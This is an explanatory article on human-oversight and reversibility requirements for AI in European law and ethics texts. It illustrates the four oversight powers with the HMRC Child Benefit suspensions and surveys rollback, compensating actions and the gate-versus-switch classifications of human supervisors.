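# Human oversight and reversibility requirements for AI in European ethics frameworks

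## What the requirements ask and where they are written

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is supervision by people who have the information, skill, authority and technical means to intervene. A system's action or decision is reversible if someone can undo it after it has taken effect. European institutions have asked for both since 2017, at first in non-binding ethical texts. The European Union put human oversight into law in 2024 with its AI Act, but the relevant duties do not apply yet.

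Human oversight and reversibility together involve four powers: supervising a system, overriding an output before it takes effect, stopping the system, and reversing an effect afterwards. These are easy to confuse, and a recent failure in a British benefits programme helps to distinguish them.

### Four powers in one case

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Broadly, only UK residents qualify. To find claimants who had moved abroad without reporting it, HMRC arranged for the Home Office to match airline data against HMRC's claimant records and identify people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries from August to October 2025, suspended each claimant's payments immediately, and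 wrote to ask for proof of residence.

Many of these people still lived in the UK. The airline data recorded when people intended to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border from Ireland looked as if they had never returned. The auditors estimate that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated were confirmed as ineligible, while 59% either proved eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records.

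The auditors describe data matching and do not call it AI, and the AI Act does not govern HMRC because Britain is outside the EU. But European drafters worry about this same sequence, in which a computer produces a match, a family loses money, and nobody looks properly at the case until afterwards.

Supervising a system means watching how it performs across many cases and noticing when it goes wrong. HMRC supervised its programme badly. No single senior official was in charge, staff made key decisions at an operational level without enough challenge, and performance measures tracked compliance far better than they tracked what happened to claimants. Supervision alone doesn't restore a claimant's payment, but without it no one would know when to use the other powers.

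HMRC had a working override in its 2024 pilot but gave it up in the full rollout. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone. If the records showed continuing employment in the UK, they dropped the match and the benefit continued. This removed 12% of matches. For the full rollout, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on, judged the check too complicated for temporary staff, and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Because the check then came after the benefit had been suspended, it could no longer prevent the suspension and could, at best, help reverse the damage.

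At the end of October HMRC used the power to stop and opened no new enquiries. This protected families the programme had not yet reached, but did not help those already waiting for their money.

HMRC had to reverse its suspension of their payments. It brought back a simplified payroll check, reinstated some payments automatically and let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone. It had completed about 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Reinstating payments does not undo the weeks a family went without them. HMRC offered compensation for financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people. It could not give the auditors an average time for reinstating payments, although how much a reversal helps a household depends heavily on how long it takes. When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it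 gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending any payments.

Article 14 of the AI Act contains versions of all four powers. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to monitor its operation and detect anomalies. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. On its face, reversing the system's "output" is narrower than reversing everything that followed from it.

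### Why the drafters want these powers

European texts give much the same reasons for these requirements: to protect human autonomy, to prevent harm, and to make somebody answerable for the result.

In 2019, an expert group wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes them in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The experts began with four principles, the first of which was respect for human autonomy. The others were prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people should be able to find out how a system reaches its results). From these they derived seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". A year later, in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the legal affairs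 committee wanted technologies that are there "to serve people and not replace or decide for them".

It is not always clear whose autonomy this protects. An official who can overrule a system can still use their own judgement, but a claimant benefits only if the official uses it well. The committee stressed the asymmetry between those who employ AI and those who are subject to it, and it wanted consumers to know how to reach a human with the power to decide.

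The stated aim of oversight in Article 14 is to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially from risks that persist after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. But preventing harm does not always support human intervention. The same European Parliament committee noted that human error plays a part in about 95% of road accidents in the Union, and saw automation as a way to reduce them. If harm were all that mattered, a machine's better record would be a reason for its supervisor to intervene less. The arguments from autonomy and responsibility do not depend on the error rate in this way.

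The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) was mainly concerned with responsibility. Parliament noted that the law of the time could not hold a robot liable, and feared that as machines became more autonomous, victims would be unable to identify who owed them compensation. It called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and concluded that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". For the long run, it asked the Commission to explore a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robots responsible for making good the damage they cause. This idea is in tension with the rest of the text, because a person's power to intervene is much of what makes it fair to hold that person responsible.

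### Kinds of document and their legal force

A reader who follows these demands through the European texts will meet documents that look alike and differ greatly in force.

The European Parliament's 2017 and 2020 resolutions are requests for legislation. The European Commission normally proposes EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Parliament to ask for a proposal. The Commission can decline if it gives its reasons. The Parliament attached two documents to its 2017 request: a code of conduct for robotics engineers, which it described as voluntary and which includes a clause on reversibility, and a model "licence" under which designers should build in kill switches. The resolution did not oblige any designer to hold the licence.

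Expert guidelines are advisory. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which published a statement on AI in 2018, is an independent body that advises the Commission's president, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A separate group of 52 experts from companies, civil society and universities wrote the 2019 guidelines. Smuha calls such guidelines voluntary by nature and says the group added a list of practical questions for developers so that signing up would not become empty publicity. The European Parliament committee called the experts' principles "a good starting point" but said they could not ensure effective protection. It argued that common principles work only when they are also in law and somebody is responsible for checking compliance.

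Still, one body's advice can inform another's work. The 52 experts discussed the ethics group's statement before any other theoretical material, and the Parliament cited the experts' guidelines when it asked for legislation.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI. Like other treaties, it binds the states that ratify it and affects companies mostly through what those states then do. The EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights bind EU institutions, and most of the ethical texts start from the values those documents set out.

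The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is law in every member state without further national legislation and can place duties directly on companies and public authorities. In 2017 the Parliament had requested a directive, which sets a result and leaves each state to legislate for it. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators around the world have mostly produced. Although the Act is binding, its rules for the high-risk uses it lists, including welfare decisions, do not apply until 2 December 2027, following an amendment in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS.

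The European Commission also publishes guidance on how it reads the Act, such as the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). This guidance helps companies and national authorities predict how the Commission will interpret the rules, but the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what they mean.

Technical standards are the least visible of these documents but may matter most to engineers. Standards bodies write them to translate a legal duty into specifications and tests. Following them is voluntary, but if the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers, so many will follow it. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, EU lawmakers acknowledged that these standards were late and that the delay had helped make compliance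 more burdensome than they had expected. Without a standard, each provider has to work out for itself what an adequate stop procedure is.

The main European texts, in order:

- February 2017: the European Parliament's resolution on civil law rules for robotics, a request for legislation with a voluntary code attached.
- March 2018: the European Group on Ethics' statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems, which is advisory.
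- April 2019: the Commission expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which are voluntary.
- October 2020: the European Parliament's resolution on the ethical aspects of AI, a second request for legislation.
- June 2024: the AI Act, a binding regulation, in force since 1 August 2024.

### Who owes what to whom

Duties under the AI Act depend on role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. It defines a deployer as an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, except for private non-professional use. A company that sells fraud-detection software to a welfare office is a provider, and the office is a deployer. An office that commissions its own tool and runs it under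 its own name is both.

Oversight duties are divided in the same way. The provider generally supplies controls such as a stop button, and the deployer supplies a person who knows when to use them. Under Article 14, the provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.

These duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two categories according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The first is AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself the product, where EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Lawmakers included benefits because people who receive them typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position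 towards the responsible authority, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 58* page.

A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics or behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a tool that translates welfare applications is not high-risk, but one that flags them for possible fraud is, even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag can itself lead to delay or suspension. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports the Commission's view that human involvement does not affect the classification. A provider therefore cannot avoid the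 high-risk class by adding human oversight, which is already a duty for systems in that class.

HMRC's programme closely resembles the fraud-flagging example, but a fixed rule that lists everybody absent for more than 12 weeks probably falls outside the Act. The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A welfare office in the EU could therefore use such a rule to cut off the same families without having to meet any of the Act's oversight requirements.

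An affected person is someone about whom a system produces an output, or whom it harms or burdens. The Act uses the term, but Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define it. The European Commission's *Article 86* page uses it in a fairly narrow sense. An affected person who is subject to a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can require the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. On that wording, a parent who loses Child Benefit qualifies, but the child, who also goes without the money, may not. Article 86 gives the parent only an explanation, while Article 14 gives the powers to override, stop and reverse to the people who oversee the system.

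## Reversing an AI system's decisions, omissions and effects

The demand that people be able to undo what a machine has done entered European AI policy through robotics. The code of conduct attached to the European Parliament's 2017 resolution has one three-sentence paragraph on reversibility, which seems to have been written with a robot and its operator in mind. A benefits decision or a sent email is harder to undo, and later texts only partly address this difficulty.

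### The 2017 principle

The code calls for a "reversibility model", a record of which of a robot's actions can be reversed and how. It lets users undo the last action or a sequence of actions and return to the "good" stage of their work.

The drafters did not describe what such a model would look like, but a simple one could be a table of actions and their inverses. A warehouse robot's table might list moving a pallet from shelf A to shelf B, which the robot can reverse by moving the pallet back if shelf A is still empty. It might also list cutting the plastic wrap off a pallet, which the robot cannot reverse. The robot must also undo a sequence of actions starting with the latest one. If it has stacked a second pallet on top of the first, for example, it has to take the second one down before it can return the first.

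The designer can also use the table before anything goes wrong. If it marks cutting as irreversible, the designer can make the robot wait for a person's approval before cutting.

The paragraph gives users the power to undo actions so that they can repair their own work, much like the undo button in a word processor. This does not fit the case of a bystander whom the robot injures, who is not a user and has no earlier stage of work to go back to.

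The same annex contains a stricter model licence for designers, under which an engineer may not deploy a robot without safeguarding the "reversibility of the operation of the system". Taken literally, this would keep surgical robots out of hospitals, because closing an incision doesn't return the patient to the state before it. The drafters probably wanted designers to preserve reversibility where the task allows it, but the licence doesn't include that qualification.

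### Does control require reversibility?

The code describes reversibility as "a necessary condition of controllability". Whether that is true depends on what controllability means.

In control engineering, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other state in a finite time. For a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is a list of n state variables and u is the input, engineers check whether the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. If a robot arm passes this test, its operator can always return it to its starting state, so the code is right under this definition.

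But this doesn't cover the vase that the arm broke on the way. If the engineer adds the state of the vase to the model, the combined system fails the test, because no signal to the arm's motors can mend the vase. Almost no machine that works around breakable things is controllable by this standard.

Policymakers usually use "control" in a more ordinary sense, to mean that people decide whether, when and how something happens, and can stop it. Control in this sense does not require reversibility. When a crew demolishes a tower block with explosives, for example, engineers survey the structure, police clear the streets, and one person holds the trigger and can call off the demolition until the last second. The demolition is tightly controlled, even though nobody can undo it afterwards.

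Reversibility isn't sufficient for control either. If a calendar program moves meetings at random, its user can't keep a schedule, even if they can restore each meeting with a click.

Still, the code's claim has some merit. The demolition crew doesn't need to be able to undo its work because it had a single act to check and did all the checking in advance. When an AI system makes hundreds of decisions a day and nobody checks each one first, the people responsible for it depend much more on being able to correct its mistakes afterwards. A more defensible principle would be that the less people check before a system acts, the more their control depends on reversing what it did. The code's wording fits this version better, since a model that records which actions are reversible is useful only if some of them aren't.

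### The "previous state" clauses of 2020

In October 2020 Parliament went further and drafted the regulation it wanted the Commission to propose. The draft, annexed to the legal affairs committee's report *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), calls for reversibility in three places.

Article 8(1)(g) covers high-risk technologies that fail to meet the safety features listed in the same article, which include cybersecurity, a fallback plan, reliable performance and accuracy. It must then be possible to temporarily disable the functions concerned and to "revert to a previous state restoring safe functionalities". Recital 16 includes much the same requirement in its description of what makes a high-risk system trustworthy.

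Recital 10 is broader, covering all decisions that AI makes or informs. It says they should remain subject to "meaningful human review, judgment, intervention and control". It adds that, however complex the technology, its deployer or user should at least be able to trigger a fail-safe shutdown, alter or halt its operation, or return it to a previous state. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create duties by itself, so only Article 8(1)(g) would have required anyone to make it possible to return the technology to an earlier state.

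The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The adopted text keeps the committee's numbering and substance for Article 8(1)(g) and recitals 10 and 16. It also keeps a drafting slip in Article 8(1)(g), which applies when a system lacks any of the features in points (a) to (g), including (g) itself. An operator whose rollback had stopped working would therefore have to respond by rolling back. The drafters presumably meant points (a) to (f).

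These clauses return only the system to an earlier state. If a bank's updated lending software starts refusing people from certain postcodes for no good reason, going back to the old version gives the next applicant a fair assessment, but the people already refused still have no loan. The draft's definition of harm covers financial loss and the loss of a job or an educational opportunity, and restoring old software repairs none of these. Parliament dealt with them separately, in an Article 13 on the right to seek redress. In the resolution itself, it also asked employers to tell workers how to request a human review that could reverse an automated decision.

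The AI Act has no equivalent of the previous-state clause. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Restoring an earlier version might correct the system quickly, but Article 20 doesn't require the provider to keep one.

### Four things that people may want to reverse

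People who ask for an AI system's mistake to be "reversed" may mean any of four things. For example, a city housing office's AI system might wrongly remove a family from the waiting list for a flat.

| What someone reverses | In the housing office | How | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | The system changed the family's status to "removed" | Change the entry back | Copies of the wrong entry in other databases |
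| A decision with legal force | The office ruled that the family is not eligible | Annul the ruling | Flats that went to other families in the meantime |
| The state of the system | A faulty update misreads household size | Restore the version before the update | Every ruling the faulty version produced |
| Consequences in people's lives | The family rented somewhere dearer and fell into debt | Often only compensation | Stress, a bad credit record, a child's change of school |

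An office can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. It may restore the software the day it finds the fault but not write to the family for months. Or it may annul the ruling but leave the faulty version running, so the system removes the family again at the next monthly check.

Annulment removes a decision's legal force, either from the start or only for the future. If an authority annuls a decision from the start, the decision counts as never having been made. The housing office would have to put the family back at its original place in the queue, with credit for the time it spent off the list. If the authority annuls the decision only for the future, its earlier effects stand, and the family would rejoin the list as a new applicant. That would help the family little if the waiting time is six years.

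Annulling a decision from the start is generally better for people whom a system has wrongly refused something. It can be unfair where the system wrongly granted something and people relied on it. If a licensing system mistakenly approves 40 electricians, annulling the licences from the start could turn their finished jobs into unlicensed work, and their customers might lose insurance cover. Annulling the licences only for the future stops the electricians from taking new jobs, but the authority then has to inspect the old ones.

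Under Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Court of Justice declares an unlawful act of an EU institution void, but it can rule that some of the act's effects stand.

Even annulling a decision retroactively changes only the legal position. Paying arrears, as with HMRC's reinstated payments, does not undo the months a family went without the money.

### Omissions

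An omission is the system's failure to act, flag or decide when it should have. A hospital's AI system might fail to mark a scan as urgent, or a welfare system might never refer an application to an official.

The liability provisions of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution refer repeatedly to the "acts or omissions" of robots, but the code's paragraph on reversibility covers only actions. Under Parliament's approach, a manufacturer might therefore have to pay for a robot's failure to act, even though the reversibility model would not cover that failure.

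This gap is hard to fill, partly because logs normally record what a system did, so an omission leaves no entry. The "black box" that Parliament wanted in advanced robots would have recorded "every transaction carried out by the machine", and Article 12 of the AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to allow for the automatic recording of events. A missed warning is neither a transaction nor an event, so to find one, someone has to know which inputs the system received and how it should have responded, and then notice that it didn't.

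When an AI system fails to act, there is no action to undo. The usual remedy is to do late what the system should have done on time, which helps only if there is still time to act. An office that discovers a forgotten application can approve it and pay arrears, but a flood warning is useless after the flood. A doctor who discovers a tumour four months after the system failed to flag it can start treatment, but the cancer has had that time to grow.

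Designers can make some omissions visible with deadlines and alerts. If a system must produce a result for every application within ten days, a timer can alert an official to any case without one. The timer catches missing results but not a wrong "nothing to report". To find that kind of error, someone has to check a random sample of unflagged cases by hand. This takes staff time, and if omissions are rare, the sample has to be large to find any.

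EU law has a similar procedure for challenging an institution's failure to act. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person must first call on the institution to act. If it has not taken a position within two months, the person has another two months to go to court. The request therefore gives the omission a definite date. But the procedure helps only people who know that something should have happened, and a patient whose scan an AI system failed to flag usually does not know.

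### What a reversal needs

Reversing an AI system's mistake depends on arrangements that somebody made before the mistake happened:

- A record of what the system did, when, to whom and on what input. The 2017 licence for designers asks that people be able to reconstruct a robot's decision-making steps. Without such a record, an office may learn that 2% of its decisions are wrong and have no means of telling which ones.
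- A saved earlier state. For a database this means a backup or a list of the old values, and for an AI system it means the previous version together with its settings.
- Someone with authority. A technician who can restore a database usually has no power to annul a benefits decision, and the official who has that power may not be able to touch the database. A full reversal takes both.
- A time limit, or really two. Staff need a deadline for putting a known error right, because the harm grows while people wait. The law also needs a point after which a decision stands, so that everyone else can rely on it. People who want to challenge an act of an EU institution generally have two months, under Article 263 of the treaty. Limits of that length suit AI errors badly where a fault becomes visible only in a year's statistics.
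- A way to trace later decisions that rest on the wrong one. If a tax system wrongly records a debt, a licensing office may refuse a permit because of it. The licensing office made a correct decision on the data it had, so nothing in its own files looks wrong. Someone has to follow the false debt from the tax office to everyone who received it.

Organisations are probably least likely to have the last of these, because it requires them to record where they send their data as well as what they do with it.

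### Rollback and compensating actions

Software engineers have two main ways to undo what a program did. They can return the data to an earlier recorded state (a rollback) or take a new action that offsets the old one (a compensating action).

Databases have had rollback for decades. A program groups several changes into a transaction, and the database records enough about the old values to restore them. If something fails partway through, the database restores the old values, starting with the most recent change, and the data look as if the transaction had never begun. Otherwise, the program commits the transaction and the changes become permanent.

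After that point, rollback is cruder. An administrator who restores Monday's backup on Friday also loses every correct change made since Monday. To remove only the wrong changes, the administrator again has to trace which later entries depended on them.

Rollback also can't undo effects outside the system. A company can restore its own database, but not a customer's inbox or another bank's accounts.

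Compensating actions handle these cases. Garcia-Molina and Salem set out the standard method in *Sagas* (1987), a paper on database transactions that take too long to run as a single unit. The programmer splits the job into steps (T1, T2, T3 and so on) and writes a compensating step for each (C1, C2, C3 and so on). If the job fails at T4, the program runs C3, then C2, then C1.

In an online order, T1 reserves the goods, T2 charges the customer's card and T3 sends a confirmation email. If the warehouse then finds that the goods are damaged, the program sends an apology email (C3), refunds the card (C2) and releases the reservation (C1). These compensating actions balance the accounts and leave the customer roughly where they started, but they don't undo everything that happened in between. The customer has read a false confirmation, and if the charge emptied their account for two days, they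 may have missed a rent payment.

These techniques matter more now that companies use AI agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out through other software, often without a person approving each one. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) single out agents' ability to change things outside the system, for instance by sending emails, writing files, posting content and executing transactions. In their survey of common uses, customer-service agents process refunds and change orders, finance agents trigger payments, and coding agents commit code and deploy it to test servers. A coding agent's changes are comparatively easy to roll back because programmers already keep every earlier version of their code, but reversing a payment to an outside supplier usually requires the supplier's cooperation.

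Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed a general undo for AI agents in *GoEX* (2024). They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a plan or code in advance. Their software lets the agent act, shows the user what happened, and offers to undo it. It uses version control for files and transactions for databases, and for online services it looks for a call that reverses the original one. Where no undo exists, the software limits the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them. The weakness of this approach is that the user has to notice a mistake while it can still be undone.

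In *STRATUS* (2025), Chen and colleagues describe a system of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services and reverses its own failed repairs without human involvement. If a repair leaves the service in a worse state than before, the system undoes it and tries something else. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many benchmark faults as earlier agents, although this reflects the whole design and not the undo alone. The setting is unusually favourable because everything the agents change is inside one computing cluster, and software can measure whether the cluster is working better than before. A welfare office has no comparable way to measure whether a family is better off.

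The agent itself can also be difficult to restore. Nannini and colleagues point out that agents may adapt during use, partly by accumulating memory. If an agent has stored false information about a customer, restoring last month's software will not correct it unless someone also restores or cleans the memory. The company that provides the agent often does not provide the underlying model, so it may be unable to return to an older model that the model's provider has withdrawn.

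Nannini and colleagues conclude that an AI agent provider's most basic task in complying with EU law is to list all of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. If the provider also listed how to reverse each action, the result would be close to the reversibility model that the European Parliament asked for in 2017.

### How the AI Act uses reversibility

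The AI Act gives overseers the power to reverse a system's output. It also uses reversibility to help decide which systems are high-risk and when companies may test such systems on the public.

Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III. A new use must fall within an area already on the list and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that from systems already listed. In judging that risk, the Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome with existing technical means (Article 7(2)(i)).

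Under the same point, outcomes that damage fundamental rights, health or safety "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". These are the same harms that can put a use on the list. Once the Commission finds that a system causes them, the company cannot rely on this criterion to stay off the list, even if it can correct any mistake within a day. It can still argue that the outcome does no such harm or, under a separate criterion, that a human can override the system in time.

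This legal rule about how to classify harms will sometimes contradict the technical facts. An office can reinstate a wrongly suspended benefit with a few keystrokes, but if the suspension harmed the claimant's fundamental rights, the Commission must still treat the outcome as not easily reversible. The rule makes sense because reinstatement doesn't undo what the claimant went through in the meantime.

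The Commission must also consider whether existing EU law provides effective redress, but Article 7(2)(k) excludes claims for damages from that assessment. A company therefore cannot argue under this criterion that its system needs no extra rules because injured people can sue for compensation.

The same criteria apply when the Commission considers taking a system off the list. In both cases, Article 7 sets out how the Commission should assess a use and does not oblige a provider to make anything reversible. The provider's duties follow only from the classification.

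Article 60 lets providers test listed high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market, outside the supervised test environments that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. In the text adopted in 2024, one condition is that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary use, where overseers need the power to reverse an output only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The reason is presumably that nobody yet knows how often a system still being tested will be wrong.

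In general, people who take part in these tests must first give informed consent. Under Article 61, the provider must tell them, among other things, how to request that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions be reversed or disregarded. Article 14 does not give people affected by a system in ordinary use a way to request this.

Participants may also withdraw at any time without giving a reason, but under Article 60 withdrawal does not affect what the testers have already done. A participant who wants an earlier decision reversed therefore has to use the reversal procedure as well.

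It isn't clear how strictly to read the condition in Article 60. Applying the rule in Article 7 there too would prevent providers from testing any system that might harm someone's health, because such harm would count as hard to reverse. But Article 7 concerns "outcomes", while Article 60 concerns predictions, recommendations and decisions. A hospital can disregard a wrong prediction before anyone acts on it, even if acting on it would cause permanent injury. On this reading, Article 60 requires testers to catch errors early enough to prevent such injuries, and a test in which the system's output takes effect at once would be difficult to justify.

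### An invented example: 300 wrong decisions

In this invented example, a regional welfare office uses an AI system that makes 500 decisions a day and gets 2% of them, or 10, wrong. The office finds the fault after 30 days, when the system has made 15,000 decisions and got 300 wrong.

| Wrong decisions | Number | What the office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a monthly allowance | 150 | Annul from the start and pay arrears |
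| Granted an allowance in error, and the family has spent it in good faith | 60 | Annul for the future only |
| Refused a place on a training course that began on day 30 and is full | 75 | Compensate only, for instance by paying for a private course |
| Refused the fare to visit a dying relative, who has since died | 9 | Neither |
| Refused help, and the office can no longer find the applicant | 6 | Neither |

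The office can annul 210 of the decisions, can only compensate for 75, and can do neither for 15, though these boundaries are debatable. The office could annul the nine travel refusals on paper and pay something for distress, but that wouldn't replace the visits. Compensation will often be due as well as annulment, since some of the 150 families will have borrowed at high interest while they waited.

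Before the office can reverse the 300 wrong decisions, it has to find them among the 15,000. If checking a decision takes 15 minutes, checking all 15,000 takes 3,750 hours, or 50 working days for ten people who each work seven and a half hours a day. If the system keeps running during those 50 days, it will add 500 wrong decisions, more than the 300 the office set out to correct, so the office has to stop or repair it first.

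Good records make the search much shorter. Suppose the log shows that the fault affected only applications from one online form, and that 1,200 people used it. The same ten people can check those applications in four days.

They still have to trace how the errors affected decisions made by other bodies. Suppose 40 of the 150 people who lost their allowance also lost a free bus pass, because the transport authority gives passes only to people who receive the allowance. The welfare office can't annul the transport authority's decisions, so it has to send the authority a list of names and ask it to act.

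Earlier discovery would have left fewer wrong decisions to correct and made some of them easier to reverse. On day 10 there would have been 100 wrong decisions, including about 25 refusals of a place on the training course. The course would not have started yet, so the office could have given those people their places.

The count of 300 excludes omissions. If the system also lost some applications before reaching a decision, the office could check all 15,000 without finding them. To find them, it would have to compare the applications it received with the decisions it issued, which it can do only if it logged the applications as they arrived.

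## The position of the human supervisor

Correcting wrong decisions afterwards is slow, so organisations that use AI usually want a person to catch errors sooner. Writers on AI disagree about that person's role. Some want a human to take part in every decision, some want a human to be able to correct the system when it goes wrong, and others want humans to set the system's limits before it starts.

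### The three arrangements of 2019

The experts who wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines distinguished three arrangements. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper from the same month, defines them as follows:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop: a person can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitors its operation.
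- Human-in-command: a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. That includes deciding not to use it in a particular situation, setting how much discretion staff have, and making sure that someone can override its decisions.

In a bank, for example, a loan officer who approves each loan is in the loop. An analyst who watches the refusal rate and can step in is on the loop, and the directors who decide that the AI system may not handle mortgages are in command.

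The paper defines human-in-the-loop and adds that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It doesn't explain why, but two examples suggest reasons. A car that brakes automatically for a pedestrian can't wait for a person to approve. A welfare office that makes 500 decisions a day could have staff check each one, but at 15 minutes per decision this would take 125 hours a day, or about 17 full-time employees, and the office would gain little from the system.

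The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI state that, other things being equal, a system needs more extensive testing and stricter governance the less oversight a human can exercise over it. The need for supervision also depends on the harm an error could cause. The European Commission notes that a system that might suggest an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer.

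The rule bases the amount of testing on how much oversight a person can exercise. This is sensible, but a company could exploit it, because the oversight a person can exercise is easier to show on paper than the oversight they do exercise. A company that has a clerk approve every output could claim the fullest possible oversight and test its system lightly, even if the clerk approves everything without reading it.

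The definitions also overlap. The power to override is listed under human-in-command, although a person on the loop needs it too. Human-on-the-loop covers intervention during design, before the system makes any decisions.

### Gate or switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the image of a loop is part of the problem. Computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" both for an annotator who labels the training examples for which a learning system's predictions are least certain and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. The system gets no labels without the annotator, but the hiring recommendation goes through with or without the manager.

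One proposal is to classify people by what would happen without them. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override an output, or to change the process itself.

Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Two neighbouring levels on a standard scale of automation illustrate the difference. At the lower level, the computer acts only if a human approves, while at the higher level it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the human falls asleep, the computer does nothing at the lower level but acts at the higher one, although the scale presents the step between them as a small increase in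 the machine's authority.

The human supervisor's position depends on the process being supervised. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. When the car brakes in an emergency, the driver is neither, because there is no time to confirm or object.

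A supervisor who watches a system all afternoon and never steps in is a harder case. If the outputs need the supervisor's signature to take effect, the supervisor still controls whether they do, however routine the signing has become. If they don't, the outputs would have been the same with nobody watching. Baum and Laux argue that the watching still had a point, because the supervisor would have stopped a defective output. A lifeguard does the same kind of work on a day when nobody gets into trouble. In practice, it is hard for employers and regulators to tell whether a supervisor was paying attention, because attentive and inattentive supervisors may leave identical records on an afternoon without errors.

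### Before, during or after

People on the loop can make their corrections at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes.

In the synchronous mode, the person can intervene before an output takes effect. This usually means watching live, but the amount of time doesn't matter. If an office holds its letters until Friday so that a reviewer can pull out the wrong ones, the review is synchronous even for Monday's letters. (If no letter could go out without the reviewer's approval, the reviewer would be a gate.)

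In the asynchronous mode, the supervisor reads daily logs or carries out weekly audits and changes how the system will treat later cases, but this does not help people whose cases the system has already decided.

In the anticipatory mode, the person sets constraints before the system acts. The driver who can't intervene in emergency braking may still be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within legal limits. Every design choice constrains what a system does later, so Baum and Laux also require that the constraints suit a particular context of use and that the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. They classify a choice that nobody can revise as ordinary design.

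### One hiring system, three arrangements

If a company receives 400 applications for a job and an AI system marks 360 for rejection, a simple way to apply Baum and Laux's test is to ask what happens when the recruiter is off sick.

| Arrangement | If the recruiter is off sick | The recruiter's position |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter must approve each rejection before the system sends it | Nobody receives a rejection | In the loop |
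| The system sends the rejections at 6 p.m. unless the recruiter removes a name | All 360 go out at 6 p.m. | On the loop, synchronous |
| The system sends rejections at once, within limits the recruiter set earlier, such as never rejecting anyone for a gap in employment | All 360 go out at once | On the loop, anticipatory |

If the recruiter in the third arrangement also studies the rejections each month and adjusts the system, that part of the work is asynchronous.

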